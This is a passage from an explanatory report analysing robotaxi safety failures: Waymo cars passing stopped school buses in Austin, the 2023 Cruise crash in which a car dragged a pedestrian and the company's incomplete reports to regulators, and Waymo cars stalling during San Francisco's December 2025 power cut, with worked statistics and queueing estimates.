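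Four hours is also too short to find a rare fault. Suppose that Waymo's cars in Austin met 500 stopped school buses a week. At 1.5 violations a week, they failed in 0.3% of encounters. If the same failure rate applied in the parking lot and the cars made 100 approaches, the chance of seeing no failure at all would be

0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

The test could easily have gone perfectly even if the fix had changed nothing.

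### A wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

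The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, the off-site staff who advise the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

The repair described in the recall could not have prevented this incident. The car had stopped correctly and sent a reasonable question to a human agent, and it drove on because the agent gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake. Waymo needs to give agents a better view, or bar them from answering without one, if the image was poor, and needs a second check on their answers if the agent made an error despite a clear image.

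An agent's wrong "Yes" keeps an empty taxi waiting a little longer, while a wrong "No" sends it past children. Waymo could therefore have the car wait unless the agent answers "No" and the car's own cameras also show that the signals are off. Waymo would still need a way to overrule the cameras when a bus's lights have jammed on, but nobody needs to make that decision within seconds.

NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in a letter dated 3 December (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), what criteria the software or remote staff use to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. The answers were due on 20 January, eight days after the incident on Oltorf Street.

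The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, the day of the Santa Monica collision. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by then, while School Transportation News reports 24 by mid-January. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its investigation also covers the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

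### What a one-line rule contains

In everyday words, the Texas rule is to stop for a school bus with its signals on and wait until it has finished. The statute, which Public.Law's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 545.066* reproduces, lists three events that end the wait. The bus moves off, its driver signals the car to proceed, or the signals go off. In the style of the formal translations of other traffic rules, this becomes

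always( bus stopped for students and signals on and same roadway → stopped until ( bus moves or driver signals or signals off ) )

Software has to determine whether each of these terms is true, and the incidents show how it can go wrong.

Waymo said the car in Atlanta could not see the bus's lights from the side street. Whether the signals were on was therefore unknown, and a program that treats unseen signals as off will drive on. The crossing arm and the students getting off were other clues. Koopman suggests that cars could treat every stopped school bus as loading, whatever its signals show. This would be safe, but the software would need to recognise a bus parked for the day, or the car could wait behind it for hours.

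In its letter, NHTSA asks about cars that pass a school bus while it is preparing to load, loading or finishing, and about any pass while the stop arm is out. On a 35 mph street like East Oltorf, a car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 25 m to stop, so it can't stop before reaching the bus if the red lights come on when it is 20 m away. Many school buses flash amber lights first, so the software should start slowing the car when it detects them.

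Traffic on a separate roadway from a stopped school bus may keep going. According to FindLaw's *Passing a School Bus; Offense*, roadways are separate only if they are divided by a physical barrier, a space where vehicles may not drive, or a clearly marked section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane doesn't count, so drivers in both directions had to stop on East Oltorf Street, which has only a turn lane. A car whose map recorded that lane as a divider would wrongly classify passing the bus as legal. The statute also refers to approaching the bus "from either direction", which doesn't clearly cover a car on a side street, as in Atlanta, until it has turned onto the bus's road.

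**Permission to resume.** A driver can observe all three events that end the wait. Neither being in the bus's way nor predicting that it is about to leave is one of them. The software behind the recall in effect added a fourth event. The bus driver's signal is hard for a machine to interpret, since an arm at the window may be waving the car on or telling it to stay. If the bus driver waves a car past while the stop arm is out, passing is legal in Texas, but the incident still belongs on the list that NHTSA requested.

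### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as explaining that "a majority of incidents occurred after" 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix.

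A recall query lets the agency ask questions and can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

The public figures don't account for that majority. Austin counted 19 violations by 14 November and about five more by mid-January. Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times, which gives no dates for them. NHTSA must therefore know of many others, perhaps from Austin later in the winter, from other cities or from Waymo's own records. Until it publishes them, outsiders can't tell how many resemble the original fault and how many the wrong answer on Oltorf Street.

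Waymo's first defence is that nobody was hurt. According to the recall report, the fault caused no collisions, and the cars' sensors could still detect people as the cars passed a bus. That makes these violations less dangerous than a distracted driver doing the same. But a child may step out from in front of the bus too close for any car to stop in time, which is partly why the law requires drivers to wait.

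The second defence compares the vehicles with human drivers. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, says that the updates finished on 17 November had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers". That is a low standard, since Austin's cameras catch more than 7,000 illegal passes a year and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on Oltorf Street had people at the wheel. Waymo's safety board considered human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the report gives no figures.

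Koopman roughly compared Waymo's 24 violations among about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 for every 100 cars, with something like 1 for every 100 human drivers. Robotaxis are on the road for much more of the day than private cars, so they probably meet more stopped buses. If they meet ten times as many, the two rates per encounter are nearly equal. Koopman makes a stronger argument that a robotaxi should do at least as well as a careful and competent driver in the same situation. Such a driver does not pass a loading school bus, so matching the average driver would not be enough.

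Waymo most recently replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. If Austin's cameras and enforcement carried on as before, this is good evidence of improvement there. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November would have produced about 30. Waymo's claim is also compatible with NHTSA's statement, because most of the later incidents could have happened between November and March. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation. The first known event, in September 2025, led to no citation, and in a city without cameras on its school buses, a driverless car could pass many stopped buses unnoticed.

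Testing both claims requires a count of encounters as well as violations. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus. If investigators also had the software version and outcome for each encounter, they could compare failure rates before and after the fix and separate the cases in which remote staff gave an answer. Estimating the human rate would require bus video in which someone also counted the drivers who stopped. If the fleet had no violations in 30,000 encounters, its true failure rate would very probably be below 1 in 10,000.

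### Suspending service at school hours

The district did not want to wait for such figures, and in its letter of 20 November 2025 it demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

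Waymo refused to suspend the service. The company said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district's police chief said Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. When Reuters asked for the reason, Waymo did not give one, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

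The request was to narrow the cars' operational design domain. This would have worked on the first morning, even if no one knew why the software failed. It would also have been expensive, since the hours total 8 hours and 10 minutes, a third of the day, and include both rush hours. Some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, who also pass school buses and crash more often than Waymo's cars. Waymo could have made a serious argument against the request on these grounds, with numbers.

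Waymo also had less disruptive options than a citywide stop. Koopman points out that school districts publish their bus stops with estimated times, and that Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo could have kept its cars off those streets for a few minutes around each pick-up, or put safety drivers in the cars that served them. Neither measure would have covered every late bus, but each would have reduced encounters while engineers worked on the software.

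By 1 December at the latest, the company knew that a car had passed a loading school bus after the fix. Continuing the service unchanged while it looked for the cause meant accepting more violations. The children at the bus stops bore most of that risk, and the school district, which represented them, could only ask the company to change the service.

### Who gets the ticket

When a school bus camera in Austin records a violation, a ticket can be issued without a driver to receive it. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* explains that, under a city ordinance, the notice is mailed to the vehicle's registered owner, which here is Waymo LLC. The company received several $300 tickets, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. If each of the 24 violations up to mid-January had led to a $300 ticket, the total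 would have been $7,200.

Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer. The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants its permit and can restrict its whole fleet, a consequence that matters more to a company than a fine does.

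Fines seem to work on human drivers. About 98% of the drivers Austin cited in one school term were not cited again that term, according to a district police official whom Koopman quotes. A robotaxi's ticket goes to the company, and the cars' behavior changes only when engineers find the fault and replace the software, although every car then changes at once.

Texas can suspend a driver's licence for up to six months after a second conviction for passing a stopped school bus, according to Texas DPS's *Drivers Urged to be Extra Cautious, Alert as New School Year Begins*. A driverless car has no personal licence to suspend, so the nearest equivalent would have been to take the fleet off the road during the hours when it kept breaking the rule, as the district had asked.

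## When the machine cannot go on: Cruise in 2023 and the San Francisco power cut of 2025

A company can decide in advance to keep its cars off the road at school hours, but a car that runs into trouble during a trip has to choose within seconds, usually between stopping where it is and pulling over first. Engineers call either result a minimal risk condition. In October 2023 a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman along the street by pulling over when it should have stayed where it was. In December 2025 robotaxis across the city should have kept moving but stood still, and one of them held up an ambulance.

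### Twelve seconds on 5th Street

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was waiting at a red light on Market Street next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars entered the junction. On the far side, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, threw her into the robotaxi's path, and drove away.

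Cruise (2024) published the fullest account of what followed, an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi touched her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
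| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Its software notices that the wheels are turning unequally and begins another stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would not have touched her if it had commanded the brakes at the moment she landed. It commanded them 0.53 s later, which is about the reaction time Schoettle assumed for a machine. Exponent puts a person's response time at 1.1 s or more even for an expected hazard, so most drivers would have hit her too.

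The robotaxi could also have braked when the Nissan hit her. The published speeds suggest that this would have prevented the second collision, though Exponent doubts it in its summary. The robotaxi was then travelling at 17.6 mph, about 23 m from the point of impact. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², it would have stopped after 8.4 m. Its software would have needed a rule to brake when somebody is struck in the next lane. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path.

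Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, also criticises how the robotaxi approached the crossing. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was on the crossing in its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing.

### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it out of traffic. According to the recall filing that NHTSA published, the response depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

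The software was no longer tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not affect the choice, because it treated everything other than a motor vehicle or a similarly large object as a possible person.

The software got the woman's position wrong. It located impacts using the position it had tracked for the object just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors could detect only one leg, which was raised and bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

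The software was designed to respond more mildly to a side impact than to a frontal one, so it selected an "outermost lane stop", which means moving to the edge of the road, instead of an "emergency stop". The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for a stopping place further on. The car set off again after being stationary for about a twentieth of a second.

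The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. A monitor intended for vehicle faults stopped it. Her body was holding the car back, one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, and the software classified the car as no longer able to drive properly. According to Koopman's reading of the investigation, the car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them.

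Exponent's analysis for Cruise found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the incident. Apart from the bad map, the program behaved as its designers had specified, so it could have passed verification. Validation should have addressed whether a car that has just hit what might be a person should be allowed to move before anyone knows where that person is. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have realised there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

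### When a stop is safe

Cruise had good reasons for making its cars pull over after some collisions. Many are trivial, and a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier stranded robotaxis for blocking streets may also have encouraged designers to get cars moving quickly.

He points out that the term "minimal risk condition" promises more than it delivers, because the industry definition doesn't require the risk to be the lowest possible. Cruise ranked its own fallbacks by how well the car could still drive. With a moderate fault, it would pull over and park. With a partial loss of its main driving system, it would slow down while steering clear of places such as junctions. With a total loss, it would stop quickly in its lane. This ranking takes account of the state of the machine but not of a person underneath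 it. (Humanoids that fall when they lose power have the opposite problem, since stopping the machine can itself cause the injury.)

Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who may be under it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. In the notation used for traffic rules, this might read:

always( collision with possible person → stationary until ( person located clear of car and remote staff agree ) )

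Waiting does little harm by comparison. If cars waited 30 s after each of 1,000 collisions, they would block one lane for a total of about 8 hours. Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car on 5th Street within 5 s of the impact. By then the car had been dragging the woman for up to 3 s, but staff could have kept it still if it had waited for them.

The rule would still depend on what the staff could see. The car's sensors had poor coverage of the space directly in front of and beneath it, so they might need to listen, check several cameras and sometimes ask a bystander. If the connection failed, the car would have to stay where it was until somebody arrived.

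Cruise paused its driverless service on 26 October and recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It had spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur. According to the recall filing, the car would have stayed still on 2 October with the updated collision software. The filing doesn't explain how the new software distinguishes this collision from one after which the car should pull over, so outsiders can't judge whether the update fixed the rule or only this case.

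### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning after the collision, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. That day the company briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise found that employees planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly. The officials did not ask about the dragging, and Cruise's staff did not mention it.

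Later that day, the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport agencies, who did ask about it. But Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA after one day and ten days, and journalists saw a clip that ended before it. The company was preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

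Quinn Emanuel attributed all this to poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and run a safety compliance programme, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the three-year agreement.

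Cruise also failed to pass information on within the company. One remote operator later recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Cruise still classed the event as a minor collision at first. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, who heard about it from a bystander. The company had a written plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned it because it took too much manual work.

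### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers were without power at one point, and describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

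Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and drivers then take turns. But a car may request confirmation of its decision from remote assistance. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts.

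The company doesn't explain exactly what prompts a car to send a request. One plausible reason is that a traffic light without power can look much like one the cameras have failed to make out. Another is that taking turns works only if other drivers have also noticed that the lights are out.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They coped well at first, according to Waymo's testimony in The Voice of San Francisco, but requests for help piled up towards the evening. Each car waited in the road for an answer, adding to the traffic jams.

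*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites Waymo's disclosure that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or nearly twice per car on average. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

### How a queue gets out of hand

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people answer requests and take 30 s each on average. Together they can answer C = 20 a minute. If requests arrive at a higher rate λ, the number waiting after t minutes is

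(λ − C)·t

and a car that joins the queue at that moment will wait (λ − C)·t / C minutes. With 25 requests a minute, 300 cars' requests are waiting after an hour, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. After two hours it takes 30 minutes. The wait keeps growing until fewer requests arrive or more people answer them.

Delays become serious even before requests exceed capacity, because they arrive irregularly. The standard formula for such queues assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer to answer than others. For the same ten people, it gives these average waits:

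| Requests per minute | Average wait before somebody answers |
|---|---|
| 10 | less than 1 s |
| 18 | 20 s |
| 19 | 50 s |
| 19.8 | almost 5 minutes |
| 25 | grows by 15 minutes every hour |

Going from 18 to 19.8 requests a minute is an increase of only 10%. A manager who watched the average wait would have seen little wrong until shortly before the system failed.

A company that plans for ordinary days can also underestimate the peak, because cars normally need help at different times. If each of 829 cars needed an agent 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 8 would need one at any given moment, and 20 agents would be enough more than 99.98% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply in a power cut, when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason within the same few hours.

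Cars waiting for help can block others, which then request help too. Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed in pictures of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the first car in a line is 200th in the queue for help, the car behind it still can't move when staff answer its request. Staff would need to help the front car first, which he warns may be difficult in a system that treats each car as independent.

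Waymo's figures leave part of the failure unexplained. The company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If all 70 had been on duty and each request had taken 30 s, they could have answered 140 a minute. The recorded halts averaged only 2.4 a minute over eleven hours. That count leaves out requests that staff answered within two minutes, and the rest may have come in sharp peaks. Far fewer operators may also have been working, or each answer may have taken much longer than 30 s. To tell these explanations apart, an outside engineer would need hourly figures for requests, staff on duty and answering times.

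### An ambulance on Natoma Street

A stalled car with an empty road behind it is mostly a nuisance. With an ambulance behind it, it can endanger a life. SFMTA's filing, which speaks for the city's emergency services as well, describes three incidents from fire department records:

- At about 2:20 p.m., the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it so that other crews could get through.
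- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. for a call near Natoma and 7th Streets met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m., the city sent firefighters to a building near Grant Avenue and told operators of automated vehicles to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocked one of the fire crews anyway. A dispatcher phoned the company at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

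Dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's line for emergency services that afternoon and evening, including 53 minutes on one call. This second queue grew long at the same time as the first. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said at the March hearing that answers were slow on both because of the surge in requests from its cars.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but this stopped new rides without clearing the streets, and most reports to the city about its cars came between 6 and 8 p.m. The company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Any car that had not yet reached the kerb had to pass through the same dark junctions to get there.

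SFMTA acknowledges that the power cut would have caused jams without any robotaxis, and that emergency calls rose by about 40%, most of them unrelated to Waymo. It also thinks its records miss many incidents, because city staff had more urgent work than counting stalled cars. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, whereas the city had recorded at least four. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told state regulators of a "small number of instances" of its cars obstructing emergency vehicles.

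The problem with the phone line had occurred before. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem after the mayor sent a text message.

### Was caution right?

Waymo's case for its checks is partly that a car that waits too long delays people, while one that misreads a dark junction could drive into the side of another vehicle or hit a pedestrian. Even if the 7,000 crossings went without incident, as Waymo says, the formula used for driverless miles gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 crossing in 2,300 goes wrong, and a person had checked some of those crossings. An engineer with only that evidence could reasonably want to keep the checks.

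The argument weakens as more cars wait. The first request of the day takes a few seconds, and a person may notice something the car has missed. Once the queue is long, the same request blocks a lane for many minutes, perhaps in front of an ambulance, and the agent's answer may be no better. An agent can also be wrong, as one was about the school bus in Austin. Waymo's developers treated stopping as the cautious choice regardless of the traffic behind the car or what the rest of the fleet was doing.

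Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the incident an "operational management failure". This seems right about any single car, which had a sensible rule for a dark traffic light and asked for help when unsure. But the cars' designers also had them wait in the road for an answer, assuming it would come quickly.

Engineers could have found Cruise's error with an ordinary test, by placing a dummy low in front of a car, letting the car hit it, and watching what the car did next. Testing a single Waymo car at a dark junction, even a thousand times, would have shown nothing wrong. To find the fault in Waymo's system, engineers would have had to simulate the whole fleet and its staff, or send the remote assistance centre several hundred requests at once as a drill.

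The two cases also show why it is hard to write one fallback for every situation. A time limit would have helped in the power cut. After a minute without an answer, a car with a clear view could have crossed slowly, and a car without one could have looked for a place at the kerb. The same time limit on 5th Street could have set the car moving with a woman underneath it. A car therefore needs a default for each kind of request it may send, in case no answer comes. After a collision that may have involved a person, that default has to be to stay still.

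### Plans for the next emergency

Waymo apologised at the March hearing and described several changes. Its product manager Chinmay Jain said the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). KQED reports that Waymo has also changed how its operations team handles power cuts and improved its staffing for major incidents, although its representative could not say how many staff it had added.

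The message to the fleet removes the cause of the December queue by giving each car the information it lacked, that the lights had no power. It may not help in a flood or an earthquake, when cars would need different information. A serious disaster might also cut the mobile network that carries the message, so the cars still need a safe default for when they receive nothing.

SFMTA has asked California's regulators to require each operator to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult the city about it, rehearse it with city agencies and update it as the fleet grows. It also wants to know how many stoppages occur, where, and how long they last. Waymo gave state regulators detailed data about December but claimed it was confidential, so the city cannot check whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations or on tram lines. Cruise had offered to report more about its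 minimal risk conditions as part of a proposed settlement in January 2024. SFCTA is pressing for better data from all operators and for permits that depend on performance.

The city's fire and emergency departments want their "avoid the area" messages about emergency zones to go straight into Waymo's software. On Grant Avenue, the messages reached the company but did not keep the car away. At the hearing, Waymo was willing to discuss the change but would not commit to it. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

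California's Assembly Bill 1777, which also lets police issue notices of noncompliance, has required operators since 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 s. The British draft principle on emergency services sets no time limit. The longest call in December lasted more than a hundred times the Californian limit. To comply during a similar emergency, a company would need staff who answer only this line, because requests from the cars would otherwise delay the calls again.

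A quick answer also doesn't guarantee that the car will be moved quickly. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told the hearing that remote operators are sometimes unable to move a car even after his crews get through to them. The firefighters then have to move it themselves, and both the city and Waymo agree that this happens too often. Under the 30-second rule, the dispatcher who called about Grant Avenue at 5:43 p.m. would have reached somebody by 5:44, but the fire crew would still have had to wait for that person to move the car.
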